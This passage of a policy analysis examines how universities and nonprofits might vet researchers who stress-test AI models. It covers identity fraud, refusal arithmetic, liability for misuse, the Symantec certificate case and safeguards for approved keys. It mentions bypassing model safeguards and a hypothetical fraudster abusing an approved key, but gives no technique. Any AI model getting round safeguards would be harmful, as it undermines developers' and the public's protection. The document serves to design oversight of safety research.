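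The EU vets social media researchers in broadly the same way. Universities supply the evidence and a regulator decides. Databrary is the clearest exception to this pattern.

### What could universities decide about AI testing?

Longpre and colleagues would give universities more power over individual applications than any of these three government schemes does. No outside panel would confirm a partner's decision. This arrangement has little precedent where a mistake could be very harmful, which is another reason to limit partners to ordinary keys at first.

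A safer arrangement would combine library cards with the UK's two-stage review. The doctoral student's university would confirm once that she is enrolled and has a supervisor. Her application would then describe the scam-message project in standard terms: fraud, filters on, 600 requests, March to May. The university could approve the project if it stayed within agreed limits. If she later wanted to use the model without filters, the application would go to an independent panel.

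The panel would need to be independent of the developer, because an AI developer has a stake in what testers find. The comparison with other fields is weakest here, since NIH has little reason to fear a cancer study that uses dbGaP and the FBI isn't the subject of anthrax research.

The UK scheme is a closer parallel to this problem, because government departments own much of the data and research may show that their policies failed. Researchers normally need the department's agreement before the panel considers their project, so a department may be able to block an awkward study early. The panel publishes summaries of the applications it rejects, with its reasons, but these might not include a department's earlier refusal.

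The public bodies also have clearer standards than a panel for AI testing would. An NIH committee can read the consent form, and the FBI has a list of disqualifying facts. The AI panel would have to decide whether a plan to break the usage policy was useful and safe enough, and its members might disagree. Agreed limits on topics, numbers of requests and depth of access would make many decisions easier, but someone would have to write them first.

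Refusing someone access also achieves less in AI testing. A biologist whom the FBI rules out can't legally get anthrax elsewhere, and a geneticist can't open a private dbGaP account, but a rejected AI tester can still open an ordinary account and send the same prompts until the developer notices. Vetting for ordinary access therefore does little to keep dangerous people away from a model. Its main benefit would be helping the developer identify which suspicious-looking accounts to leave alone, and a half-hour review like a signing official's might be enough for that.

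## Could universities and nonprofits vet well, and whom would they leave out?

Even a half-hour review has to establish something about the applicant. A vetting body could check five things.

| Check | How the vetting body might do it | What a pass shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Government ID and a live photo, or a meeting | The applicant is probably the person named on the ID | Whether that person means harm |
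| Affiliation | Staff or student records | The institution employs or has enrolled the applicant | Why the applicant wants access |
| Purpose | A test plan and follow-up questions | The plan is plausible and useful | Whether the applicant will follow it |
| Competence | Publications, past reports of flaws, certificates | The applicant has done similar work before | How careful the applicant will be this time |
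| Account security | Login method, devices, storage of the API key | Outsiders would struggle to take over the account | Whether the applicant will lend the key to someone |

Identity is the cheapest of these to check. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025), a proposal for giving verified users answers on dangerous subjects, puts the one-time cost of established identity-checking services at under $2 per user. One of its examples is ORCID, a registry that gives each researcher a permanent number. But anyone can create an ORCID record, so the number alone is weak evidence of who someone is.

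California's community colleges have unusually good evidence on how identity and affiliation checks fail, because criminals enrol there under false names to collect student aid. The California Community Colleges Chancellor's Office reports that confirmed fraudulent applications halved within two weeks after it introduced identity checks in early 2024. But CalMatters' *California community colleges crack down on fake students stealing financial aid* reports that the share of applicants the office suspected of fraud rose from about 25% in January 2024 to 34% in spring 2025. The checks were still optional then, which probably explains part of the rise. Fraud has fallen this year, and the checks became compulsory in August.

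California colleges had 223,000 suspected fake enrolments in 2024, according to an Associated Press analysis carried by Fortune (2025). A vetting body that relied on those colleges' enrolment records could have approved many of the fake students. Doctoral students are harder to fake because a supervisor normally meets them, so affiliation is better evidence that a person is real at some institutions than at others. Colleges can't count the frauds that succeed, as CalMatters points out. A vetting body for AI testing would likewise struggle to count its own mistakes.

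A genuine affiliation shows that someone works or studies at an institution, but it doesn't prove good intent. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, recommends that verified scientists under institutional oversight get answers to some questions that models should refuse to answer for the public. It also lists obstacles to this, including shared credentials, faked affiliations, uneven oversight and the difficulty of verifying "intent, not just identity".

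Reviewing a test plan helps only a little in judging intent, because a dishonest applicant can write a sensible plan. The plan is more useful later, when someone can compare it with what the account is doing. Competence is easier to judge in fields that already have licences. For example, *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* suggests using government certificates for handling dangerous pathogens. But no certificate would show that the doctoral student can judge scam messages in a dozen languages.

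An honest, competent researcher can also lose control of an account. Jisc's *Threat intelligence reveals increase in compromised credentials on the dark web* reports more than 144,000 stolen logins for UK education and research in the year to June 2026. Jisc runs UK universities' network and provides them with security services, so it has some interest in stressing the threat, and many of the passwords were probably out of date. But in DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), 23% of the UK colleges and universities that had noticed a breach or attack said someone had used their accounts or systems for illicit purposes. The survey covered only 33 colleges and 49 universities, so the true figure could be quite different.

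A stolen account can cause harm beyond its owner's institution. The Record's *'Payroll pirate' hackers diverting salary payments from university employees, Microsoft says* describes criminals who used 11 compromised accounts at three universities to target people at 25 universities. If someone stole an approved tester's account, the developer might ignore suspicious requests that it would investigate from anyone else. Access keys that expire with each project and physical security keys for logging in would reduce this risk more than a longer interview would.

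### Would the university answer?

Vetting also requires someone at the university to make a decision. Lavinda, a chemist, studied what she calls the authorisation gap between getting access to a model and getting permission from one's own institution to use it.

She first examined the public terms of academic access programmes as they stood on 19 September 2026. Of 15 candidates, ten met her criteria. Six belonged to AI developers, and the others were NAIRR and the schemes at Toronto, Connecticut and Stanford. Across all ten, she found three hidden requirements that only an institution could meet, though she had expected many.

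The programmes were generally clear about who could apply. Nine stated at least one condition, and five accepted only certain types of institution. They were much vaguer about what happened after an award:

- six did not state how long access would last
- seven reported no measure of whether anyone used the access or what came of it
- five to seven left liability unstated, including for people added to an account
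- eight or nine did not make clear that winners could start their intended work without further action by their institution

The last figure includes programmes whose terms were merely ambiguous, so it doesn't mean that eight or nine awards ran into trouble.

Lavinda then followed one award, her own, which was a free 25-seat workspace for a scientific team. She wanted supervised students to use it with published papers and public data. Her university's policy told staff to contact the IT department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one, so she asked whether her plan complied and what approval she needed. The system created a ticket automatically, but eighteen days later nobody had replied, even to tell her who would decide. The university still hadn't answered when she published the paper.

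The study is limited by inconsistent classification. Lavinda used AI models to help classify the programmes' terms in two separate passes. The passes agreed completely on how long access lasted and which institutions could apply, but they agreed on liability for only six of the ten programmes and on the route from award to use for only five. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance, was 0.355 for liability and 0.275 for the route to use. One pass counted 54 eligibility conditions and the other counted 37 in the same documents. Lavinda reports both results where they differ, so some of her findings are ranges.

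The case study covers a single university, and Lavinda was a participant in it. Eighteen days isn't long by university standards, and UK accreditation for official statistics takes three to five weeks. Staff may have been discussing her request without telling her. As she acknowledges, the case shows how a request can stall but not how often this happens.

Still, her question was easier than those a vetting body would face. She wanted to use an ordinary product with public data, whereas a safety tester wants permission to do things the product's rules forbid. A university where nobody can answer a request like hers is unlikely to handle a safety tester's well. Some universities would review testers willingly, as Longpre and colleagues expect, but others may like the idea and never assign anyone to do it.

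Delegation could also narrow the gap if one office could issue the key and give the university's own permission at the same time. Lavinda recommends that institutions publish who decides, what evidence they need, how long a decision should take and how to appeal. She also wants access programmes to report how many awards lead to use, and how soon. A developer could ask a university for this information before signing an agreement with it.

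### How many honest people would a good check refuse?

Suppose a vetting body decides every case, and does it well. Of 10,000 applicants, 10 are malicious. The check stops 90% of them and wrongly refuses 5% of the honest applicants. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody knows the real ones.

| | Malicious | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |
| Refusals | 9 | about 500 | about 509 |
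| Approvals | 1 | about 9,490 | about 9,491 |

The check makes the approved group safer. One applicant in 1,000 was malicious, compared with about one in 9,500 of those approved. But only 9 of the 509 people refused, or less than 2%, were malicious. Honest applicants outnumber attackers by 999 to one, so wrongly refusing even a small share of them leads to far more refusals than refusing every attacker.

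Changing the assumptions doesn't alter this much. If the check wrongly refused only 1% of honest applicants, about 8% of those refused would be malicious. If 100 applicants were malicious instead of 10, the share would be about 15%, and ten attackers would get through. In every case, someone who knew only that an applicant had been refused should still assume that the applicant was honest.

The check should be stricter for riskier kinds of access. A lenient check makes sense for an ordinary key, which gives an attacker little that a normal account wouldn't, while 500 mistaken refusals could mean 500 delayed or abandoned projects. If the applicants wanted a model without its safeguards, one mistaken approval could be much worse than 500 mistaken refusals.

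### What happens with twenty vetting bodies?

Longpre and colleagues want many partners, so that no single organisation can shut a researcher out. But an attacker refused by one partner could also try another.

If an attacker applies to n bodies and each wrongly accepts him with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all of them refuse him is (1 − p)ⁿ. His chance of getting at least one approval is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 0.1, as in the example above, that chance is 10% with one body, 41% with five and 88% with twenty.

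In practice, the bodies' errors would be partly correlated. If all twenty used the same identity service, a forged passport would probably get the same result at each. In the extreme case, where every body makes the same mistakes, the attacker's chance stays at 10% however often he applies. But an attacker might learn from each refusal and do better next time. If universities vetted only their own members, he would have to join each one before applying, so the problem mostly concerns nonprofits and other bodies that accept outsiders.

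Vetting bodies could stop repeated attempts by sharing records of refusals. California's colleges already share the fraudulent applications they detect. If every body treated one refusal as final, the attacker's chance would fall back to 10%, as long as the identity check could recognise him if he reapplied.

But the shared list would contain about 500 honest people and nine attackers. One reviewer's mistake or grudge would count against an honest researcher at every other body. The list would also be sensitive, because it would show who had wanted to test which model for what. A developer that saw it could identify its critics, and an employer might read a refusal as evidence of bad character, which it almost never would be.

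Second chances help honest applicants far more than they help attackers. If everyone refused by one body could apply to a second, and errors were independent, the number of honest applicants left without approval would fall from about 500 to 25. The expected number of attackers approved would rise from one to 1.9. With three attempts, about one honest applicant would be left without approval, and the expected number of attackers approved would be 2.7.

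The vetting bodies could allow each applicant two or three attempts a year and share only the number of attempts, not the reasons for refusal. They could keep a separate list of proven deception, such as forged documents, and let people see and correct their own entries. Even this would require a shared record of who had applied, which somebody would have to run securely. For access without safeguards, where a single attacker could do more harm, it might be safer to allow one attempt followed by an appeal.

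The sums overstate an honest applicant's chances, though. If one body refuses someone for lacking a university address, the next nineteen probably will too.

### Who has no institution to vouch for them?

Independent researchers are the most obvious group to be left out. Five of Lavinda's ten programmes accept only certain types of institution, and the developers' security programmes mostly reserve their higher tiers for organisations. A university could vet outsiders too, but it has no employment records for them, no supervisor to ask and few ways to discipline them.

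Artists may also be left out. The 2024 paper lists no institution for Reid Southen, the artist whom Midjourney suspended. Vetting would have protected his account only if a university or nonprofit had agreed to sponsor someone it didn't employ, and a cautious sponsor might have wanted to stay out of a copyright dispute.

Journalists have a further reason to stay away, because they would have to describe an unpublished investigation to an organisation that has an agreement with the company they are investigating. Testing also carries legal risk. Longpre and colleagues note that when OpenAI sought to dismiss The New York Times's lawsuit, it alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. Such allegations might make a university's lawyers reluctant to approve similar research.

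Small colleges may have nobody to run a vetting office. Their researchers could win the same award as colleagues at a large university and still be unable to use it. Lavinda notes that where no route to approval exists, the first researcher has to find or create one while the award is running out.

Some people would also fail the identity check. California's community college officials tell colleges to prepare for applicants who lack the necessary technology, whose documents need further review, or who are under 18 (Ferguson, Hadsell and Hayward, 2026, *Implementation of Required Digital Identity Verification*). A vetting body with applicants from many countries would see more unfamiliar documents than a Californian college does. It might be tempted to refuse applicants from whole countries, as NIH did with requests for genetic data.

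### What African evaluators could and couldn't control

Getting approved doesn't solve every problem either. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined what African researchers could do once they were taking part in AI evaluations. Their framework, called PAAI, has four parts:

- power, meaning who decides what to test and who controls the computers, money and model access
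- access, meaning the terms on which evaluators can use those resources
- adequacy, meaning whether the evaluation is rigorous enough and suits the place it is supposed to inform
- independence, meaning whether evaluators can choose their targets, publish and carry on without a provider's approval

They divide power into design authority, which covers the harms, tasks and scoring, and infrastructure authority, which covers the resources. A team can have one without the other. Three researchers separately classified the same 12 African projects from 2022 to 2025, then settled their disagreements.

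| Arrangement | Who held power | Projects | Independence of African participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Outsiders controlled the resources and all or part of the design | Kenya's work in two international tests; two medical studies led from the US and Spain | None or minimal in the tests; not assessed in the medical studies |
| Dependent innovation | African teams led the design but did not control the resources needed to run tests | Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench, which test models in African languages; two reviews that ran no models | Partial for the three benchmarks; limited to critique or analysis for the reviews |
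| Constrained independence | African teams led the design and controlled all or some of the resources | Sunbird, SAfriSenti and Lelapa | High for Sunbird and SAfriSenti; partial for Lelapa |

Uhura shows that researchers can design a test without controlling whether they can run it. An African research community translated two sets of questions into six languages and used them to test OpenAI and Anthropic models. OpenAI supplied free credits, and several co-authors worked there. The team published its results independently, but it would have had to stop testing if the companies had withdrawn access.

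SAfriSenti, a collection of more than 115,000 tweets in five Southern African languages, had no dedicated funding. The South African universities involved used their own computers, paid for some cloud services and relied on volunteers to label the data. They worked largely independently and at modest cost, but they were adapting existing models that they could run themselves, which isn't possible for teams that want to test Claude or ChatGPT.

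Adan and colleagues also read the terms of the credit and grant programmes that these projects used. None offered long-term access that renewed automatically, and none of the commercial programmes had public rules on what researchers could publish. IrokoBench depended on five short-term sources. A vetting body that approved one project at a time would leave such teams with the same uncertainty, and they might be unable to repeat a test when the developer released a new model.

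### The joint tests by AI safety institutes

To see whether scarce money alone explained these patterns, Adan and colleagues also studied three tests that government AI safety institutes ran together between November 2024 and July 2025. In each test, the institutes that led it also ran the models.

In the second exercise, Kenya's staff checked the models' answers in Swahili and wrote the analysis for that language. Singapore ran all the main tests on its own platform and wrote the scoring guide. Kenya had a larger role in the third exercise, writing ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Only one other institute outside the leaders contributed new tasks. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks, and the leaders' methods determined the scores. The reports record no tests run by Kenya in any of the three exercises.

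They record none by Canada either, so national income does not fully explain who ran the models. Canada translated and analysed Cantonese and Farsi, much as Kenya did for Swahili. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that either country may have preferred this role.

The division of work may have made mistakes harder to catch. In the third exercise, the automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers 15% to 41% of the time, depending on the scoring model. In most categories, disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. Kenya's staff were well placed to notice bad scores in Swahili but didn't control the scoring system. Adan and colleagues do not claim that this division of work caused the errors.

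Kenya's fraud tasks resemble the doctoral student's study of scam messages. Someone who speaks Swahili every day would probably judge such a message better than the student could, and would know which bank or government office a local scammer would imitate. If that speaker had to ask a partner in another country to run each test, they could contribute their knowledge but couldn't follow up a surprising result.

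The evidence is limited. The 12 projects are those with enough public documentation to study, and something marked "not documented" may still have happened. Two of the three joint exercises are also among the African projects, so the comparison between the two groups isn't independent. Adan and colleagues define independence to include the ability to run and repeat tests, which partly guarantees that teams with their own resources will score higher. The more informative finding is that control over design alone never gave a team more than partial independence. None of the cases involved a vetting body refusing an African applicant, so they can't show how often that would happen.

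### What would it cost to include them?

Nonprofits such as EleutherAI could sponsor people without an institution. A sponsor could check an applicant's identity, look at their past work and assign an experienced member to supervise their first project, as UK accreditation does for less qualified researchers.

Vetting would take staff time. If 1,000 unaffiliated people applied each year and each application took two hours, the sponsor would need a little more than one full-time employee, not counting time spent on flagged keys. Charging applicants would exclude some of the people the scheme was meant to help. A sponsor that had to answer for misuse might also favour people it already knew, which would again give well-connected applicants an advantage. It could reduce that risk by giving strangers a key with a low request limit and raising the limit after a first project without problems,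 though newcomers would then start more slowly.

News organisations could vouch for their own reporters, and a press association could do the same for freelancers. To protect unpublished stories, the vetting body might accept a broad topic, such as fraud or election information, instead of a detailed plan. It would then have less to compare with the account's prompts if the developer flagged it.

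Small colleges could share one vetting office, much as Connecticut's colleges already share a committee that awards computing credits. A shared office would know applicants less well than their own departments do, so each college would still need someone to confirm the basic facts. California has a sensible approach for people whom identity software rejects. Ferguson and colleagues require colleges to have a local process for applicants who can't verify themselves online, which can include meeting them in person. Meeting in person is harder when the applicant lives on another continent, though a university near the applicant could make the check.

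Researchers outside rich countries need vetting bodies in their own regions, with their own keys. Adan and colleagues recommend giving evaluators direct access to models and computing power, written terms that last several years, and the right to publish separately and keep using the tools they helped build. This would cost much more than adding foreign names to an American university's list, because it would require permanent staff and computing power. Developers would also have to assess organisations they didn't know, and the developers' home governments could still restrict access by nationality, as the US government did in June 2026.

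Every extra vetting body would also give an attacker another place to apply. This is a minor drawback for ordinary keys, especially with a limit on attempts. For models without safeguards, regional bodies could confirm an applicant's identity and competence, then pass the application to a single independent panel, provided the panel included people from the regions it served.

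## Who answers for misuse by an approved researcher?

Even a good check will occasionally approve an attacker. Suppose one works at the same university as the doctoral student with the scam messages. The vetting office approves his plan for a similar study and gives him a key. He then impersonates a real bank in messages to 20,000 people and steals $1 million. The developer's system flagged the key twice, but staff dismissed the alerts because the key belonged to an approved tester.

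The researcher is to blame but may have no money left by the time anyone finds them, so the victims might seek compensation from the university or the developer. The table shows what each could owe. It is partly inference, because the law differs between countries and much of it is unsettled for AI models.

| | What a contract could require | What the law might add |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Give up the key, help the investigation, accept discipline from the university | Prosecution for fraud; compensation for the victims |
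| Vetting body | Report the misuse, lose some or all of its keys, repay the developer's costs | Compensation if it was careless, or in some cases because it employed him |
| Developer | Monitor the key, tell the university about alerts, bear part of the cost | Compensation if it was careless, for example in dismissing the alerts |

The victims would probably struggle to win a claim against the university. They would have to show that it owed them a duty of care, that a careful office would have refused him, and that a refusal would have prevented the fraud. The last point would be hard to prove because he could have written the same messages from an ordinary account. Employers often have to pay for harm that staff cause in the course of their work, but a private fraud would usually fall outside a researcher's job, and a student may not be an employee.

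A legal safe harbour wouldn't protect the researcher, and it might not protect the university either. The promise not to sue that Longpre and colleagues drafted for developers covers people "conducting good faith research", and the university approved research rather than conducting it. A delegation agreement should therefore specify whether the developer can sue a vetting body that made an honest mistake.

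The draft promise also covers only the developer's own legal claims. The paper's abstract mentions "indemnifying" research, which normally means covering someone's losses. But if a bank sued an honest tester, the developer would only have to make it known that the research was in good faith. A university's approval also couldn't make a crime legal. Longpre and colleagues warn that knowingly generating certain images is illegal in some places even for red teaming, and they recommend that governments create protections for such work.

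### What could "responsible" mean?

Under the 2024 proposal, partners "would be responsible for any misuse tied to their API keys". The proposal doesn't define "responsible", which could mean very different things.

Holding a partner university responsible for misuse could mean only that the developer revokes its keys. The university would owe nobody money, but its honest researchers would lose access along with the attacker. Responsibility could also mean that the university repays the developer's costs, including any claims that victims bring. OpenAI already asks for something similar from organisations that want access for biology. Under the harshest reading, the university compensates the victims itself. A contract with the developer couldn't fully settle that, because the victims didn't sign it and could still sue the developer.

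Read literally, "any misuse" includes misuse of a key stolen despite good security, and misuse that the developer could have stopped. Much approved testing would also count as misuse under the ordinary usage policy, so an agreement would need to define misuse as a departure from the approved plan. Many current access programmes avoid these questions by not mentioning liability, which leaves a university's lawyers to assume the worst about its liability.

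Export controls could add another duty. US rules generally treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the US as an export to that person's home country. Universities rely heavily on an exemption for fundamental research, which applies to results that researchers are free to publish. The exemption does not generally cover confidential technology that a company provides for the research, and a university can lose the exemption by accepting certain limits on publication. The risk is probably small with an ordinary key, which gives a researcher little that other customers don't get, but it would be greater with access to a model's weights or design.

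A vetting body might also have to enforce sudden restrictions, such as the US government's order in June 2026 barring foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. A university usually knows its researchers' nationalities, so it could have kept access open for some of them when Anthropic cut off everyone. But it would then have had to exclude some of its own students, and would have been answerable if it got someone's status wrong.

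### How much of the loss should the vetting body bear?

Making the vetting body pay for all the harm from misuse may make it careful, but could also lead it to reject testers who are worth approving. As an example with invented figures, suppose approving a tester is worth $200 to the vetting body, perhaps in reputation and shared findings, and $5,000 to society as a whole. If the tester turns out to be an attacker, the misuse costs society $1 million.

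Suppose misuse would cause a $1 million loss, and each approval gains society $5,000 but gains the approving body only $200. If the risk of misuse is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $1,000 per approval, so approval is right. But a body that bears more than 20% of the loss does better by refusing, because it expects to pay more than the $200 it gains. If the risk is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $10,000 and refusal is right, but a body that bears less than 2% of the loss still gains by approving.

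More generally, let *p* be the risk of misuse, *L* the loss, *B* the benefit to society, *b* the benefit to the vetting body and *s* its share of the loss. An approval is worthwhile for society when *pL* < *B*, which here means a risk below 1 in 200. The body will approve when *spL* < *b*. The two conditions are the same when *s* = *b*/*B*, or 4% in this example.

| Share of the loss the body bears | Highest risk it accepts | Effect |
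|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 50 | It approves some people it should refuse |
| 4% | 1 in 200 | Its decisions match society's interest |
| 20% | 1 in 1,000 | It refuses some people it should approve |
| 100% | 1 in 5,000 | It refuses many more of them |

So a body that receives only a small part of the benefit should bear only a small part of the loss. If "responsible for any misuse" means full liability, the university will refuse everyone whose risk is between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 200, even though society would gain from approving them. Unfamiliar applicants would probably suffer most, because the university can't easily show that their risk is low.

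But bearing only 4% of the losses gives the body little reason to check carefully. Suppose an extra check costs $100 and cuts the risk of a $1 million loss from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The check saves society $500 on average but saves the body only $20, so the body skips it. A larger share would encourage more checking but would also make the body refuse more good applicants.

A contract could deal with the two problems separately. The developer and the university could agree on the checks in advance, with someone else paying for them. A university that had done the checks would owe at most $40,000 of the $1 million, while one that had skipped them could owe much more. The developer, which can read the prompts and switch off the key, would bear most of the remaining loss. It might refuse to sign on those terms, though, or demand a veto over risky applicants. Insurance could cover part of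 the cost if an insurer would price a risk with so little history.

The example leaves out that nobody knows the real risks and that money can't repair some harms, such as deaths. It also assumes that the vetting body cares only about its own average gains and losses. A university may value research for its own sake, or it may fear a bad headline far more than a $40,000 bill. A nonprofit with $50,000 in the bank can't pay $1 million, whatever its contract says. Since a refused attacker can often use an ordinary account instead, approving the wrong person for an ordinary key adds less harm than the example suggests.

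### When Symantec's partners skipped the checks

The best-documented failure of delegated authorisation online involved website certificates. A certificate lets a browser confirm that it has reached the real site. Issuers are supposed to check that the applicant controls the site's address, and browser makers decide which issuers to trust.

Symantec, then one of the largest certificate issuers, let four partner companies check applicants and issue certificates under its name. It wanted partners who knew local languages and business practices, much as Longpre and colleagues want researchers vetted by bodies that know them. On 19 January 2017, Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, reported about 270 suspicious certificates that he had found in public logs. They came from several issuers, and CrossCert, a Symantec partner in South Korea, had issued 127 of them.

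CrossCert's staff had taken Symantec's training and passed its exams. According to Symantec's account, *Issue T*, its software had correctly flagged the certificates. But CrossCert's managers wanted the certificates for testing and authorised staff to override the warnings. Most flags were false alarms, so staff routinely cleared them. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* adds that Symantec had no process for reviewing the overrides.

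Symantec relied mainly on outside audits to supervise its partners. CrossCert had reduced the scope of its audit to save money, and the auditor's report didn't mention this. All 127 certificates also fell outside the year that the latest audit covered. The audit of another partner, Certsuperior, found serious problems, including poorly trained staff and an insecure network. Symantec made the company fix them, but didn't check the certificates already issued until it decided to close the whole programme.

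In March 2017 Google raised the count of certificates from 127 to "at least 30,000". Symantec called Google's statements "exaggerated and misleading", according to CircleID (2017). The two figures seem to measure different things. Mozilla lists 127 confirmed cases, more than 10,000 CrossCert certificates that Symantec promised to revalidate, and more than 20,000 from its other partners that it promised to review. The larger figure therefore probably covers certificates that nobody could vouch for, most of which may have been fine. Mozilla's account of the CrossCert case describes no attack that used them.

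Symantec was still punished severely. Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set out a schedule for Chrome to stop trusting all certificates from Symantec's old system, and Symantec decided to sell the business to another issuer, DigiCert. Symantec's own conduct was also a reason. In 2015 it had admitted that its employees had issued test certificates for other companies' sites, including Google's. Google responded by requiring Symantec to record all new certificates in public logs from June 2016, as Mozilla's *Bug 1232217* notes. That requirement probably helped Ayer find CrossCert's later test certificates.

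Symantec had issued more than 30% of all valid certificates in early 2015, so many sites would have broken if Chrome had stopped trusting its certificates all at once. In the public discussion of Google's first proposal, one site owner complained of harm to "30,000+ innocent bystanders". Another participant replied that nobody can rely on anything an untrustworthy issuer has done. Google chose to remove trust gradually. It announced the final schedule in September 2017, stopped trusting the oldest certificates in April 2018 and planned to reject the rest that October. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* confirms that Chrome carried out the removal in stages.

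The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group of issuers and browser makers, also voted in July 2017 to change its rules so that issuers could no longer delegate the check that an applicant controls a site's address. Its *Ballot 204* (2017) explains that audits of delegates were not always compulsory and might never reach the browser makers. All four browser makers and 12 of the 13 issuers that took part voted in favour, and the other issuer abstained.

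Issuers may still delegate other checks, such as confirming a company's identity. Under the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, outside delegates must be audited at least once a year and must stop doing the checks if they fail the audit. The issuer and its delegate can agree how to divide the costs, but the issuer remains fully responsible "as if the tasks had not been delegated". This is almost the opposite of the 2024 proposal, which makes the partner responsible. If the Forum's rule applied to AI testing, victims could hold the developer responsible, and the developer could then recover an agreed share of the costs from the university.

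The rules are looser for an organisation that approves certificates only for itself. The issuer first confirms which web addresses belong to the organisation, then rejects requests for any others. A university that vetted only its own members could have a similar arrangement, with lighter supervision than a nonprofit that vets strangers.

### Controls for approved accounts

An approved key resembles CrossCert's overrides, because it leads the developer's staff to disregard warnings they would otherwise act on. In the bank scam example, the monitoring worked, but staff disregarded its warnings because the key was approved. The CrossCert case suggests several controls.

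| Problem with certificates | Control for AI testing |
|---|---|
| Symantec didn't review the overrides | Log every alert that staff dismiss because a key is approved, and have someone else review a sample |
| Certificates didn't show which partner had issued them | Give each project its own key, linked to the body that approved it |
| Audits missed some certificates and periods | Choose approvals at random and compare the prompts with the plan |
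| Symantec was slow to disclose problems | Set a deadline for reporting misuse, stolen keys and mistaken approvals |
| Customers suffered for the issuer's mistakes | Give notice before cutting off an institution, and let other vetting bodies take over its honest projects |

A certificate issuer must recheck a random 3% of a delegate's work every quarter if the delegate has no qualifying annual audit. Under the same rule, a university with 200 active projects would have six checked each quarter. If ten of the 200 approvals were bad, the chance of finding at least one would be about 27% in a quarter and 71% over a year, with a fresh sample each time. If there were only one attacker, the quarterly chance would be 3%. Spot checks are therefore useful for finding a careless vetting office, but continuous monitoring is more likely to catch a lone attacker.

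Public logs would be harder to copy. Ayer could spot bad certificates as an outsider because they contained the word "test" or "example", but a list of approved testers wouldn't show which of them were dishonest. It would also identify people who may want privacy. A vetting body could instead publish how many projects it had approved, and how many keys it had suspended and why.

Security needs its own controls. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, examined the risks of giving outside evaluators access to closed models. Their RUSI report, which Google supported, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. It covers seven kinds of risk:

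- theft of the model
- reconstruction of how the developer built it
- tampering with the model
- bypassing its safeguards
- accidental exposure of sensitive information
- theft of an evaluator's login details
- access that remains active after the work ends

The report rates how much each type of access adds to each risk. For ordinary prompts and answers, only bypassing safeguards gets a high rating. Many safety testers are supposed to attempt this, so the rating can't be used to distinguish an honest tester from an attacker. Copying the model by training another one on its answers and stealing login details both get a medium rating. The ability to change the model's internals carries the most risk overall. The report calls its ratings indicative, and some of the threats are still hypothetical.

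Stolen logins and leftover access are a concern at every level, and the remedies are ordinary. Hurel and colleagues recommend hardware security keys, credentials that expire automatically, and searches for dormant accounts. They also want contracts to require notice of security breaches and to include liability waivers or safe harbours for good-faith research. They make the developer responsible for every technical control, and the developer and evaluator jointly responsible for every contractual one. A scheme with a vetting body would have to divide these duties again. For example, the university could tell the developer when a student leaves, which the developer would otherwise have no way of knowing.

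Penalties should start small. The developer could suspend one project's key immediately, and the university could then recheck the same reviewer's other approvals. If it found more mistakes, it would lose the power to approve new projects, but existing ones would continue. The developer would end the whole agreement only as a last step, with perhaps 60 days' notice, unless the university itself had taken part in the misuse. Giving each project its own key makes the notice period safer because the developer can still stop any dangerous project at once.

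Each step also needs a deadline. Symantec let UniCredit, a bank that ran its own system for issuing certificates, continue for months without a proper audit. Symantec finally told the bank to stop issuing them, but let it keep part of the system running to avoid disruption. Symantec revoked the bank's authority only after it issued another certificate. A developer might be just as lenient with a university that was also a large customer.

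### Can the developer monitor confidential research?

A developer can use the same logs to catch an attacker and to see what an honest critic is working on. If it noticed the doctoral student's tests, it could fix the model's responses to her exact prompts before she published, making the model look safer than it was. Prompts may also contain private material, such as messages from fraud victims who agreed to help with a study.

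The developer receives a researcher's prompts even on an ordinary account, where they are a few hundred requests among millions. An approved key marks them as research and makes them easier to find. It helps if only the university holds the researcher's name, though a test in an unusual combination of languages might still identify her.

The agreement could also restrict who reads the logs. The developer's misuse team would have access, but it couldn't pass the prompts to product, legal or press staff except in an emergency. The university would struggle to check this, so an outside auditor could inspect the record of who had opened the logs. The auditor could also do the spot checks under a confidentiality agreement, so researchers wouldn't have to show unpublished work to colleagues in the vetting office.

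When the developer flags a key, it could ask the university a narrow yes-or-no question, such as whether the project covers bank fraud in Swahili this month, without seeing the whole research plan. The developer has to ask the right question, though. In the bank scam, the university would have said yes if asked whether the project covered fraud, but no if asked whether it covered imitating a real bank. For requests about weapons or pathogens, a yes or no would probably not be enough, and an independent expert might need to see both the plan and the prompts.

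Researchers can protect their results too. The student could hold back a fifth of her prompts until the last day. If the model refused the earlier prompts far more often than the similar ones she had held back, she would have reason to suspect a targeted fix, and she could report both refusal rates.

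## Could the vetting body come to serve someone else's interests?

Even a competent, well-run vetting body could be captured, meaning that it comes to serve those it deals with or depends on instead of the public. The economist George Stigler made the idea famous in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), where he argued that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A company has enough at stake in each decision to pay people to influence the regulator, while most members of the public lose too little to notice. An AI developer would likewise deal with a vetting office every week, while the people whom an untested model might harm would probably never hear of the office.

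Regulators can be captured without being bribed. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (James Kwak, 2014) describes regulators who come to share an industry's outlook because they admire its people or move in the same circles. A vetting body could be captured in at least four ways.

| Route | How it might work | What an observer might see |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on the developer | The body needs the developer's money, its API keys or a renewed agreement | Projects likely to embarrass the developer take longer or fail more often than similar projects about its rivals |
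| Pressure from government | Officials control grants, contracts or export rules | Approvals for some topics or nationalities fall after an official complaint, though the written criteria stay the same |
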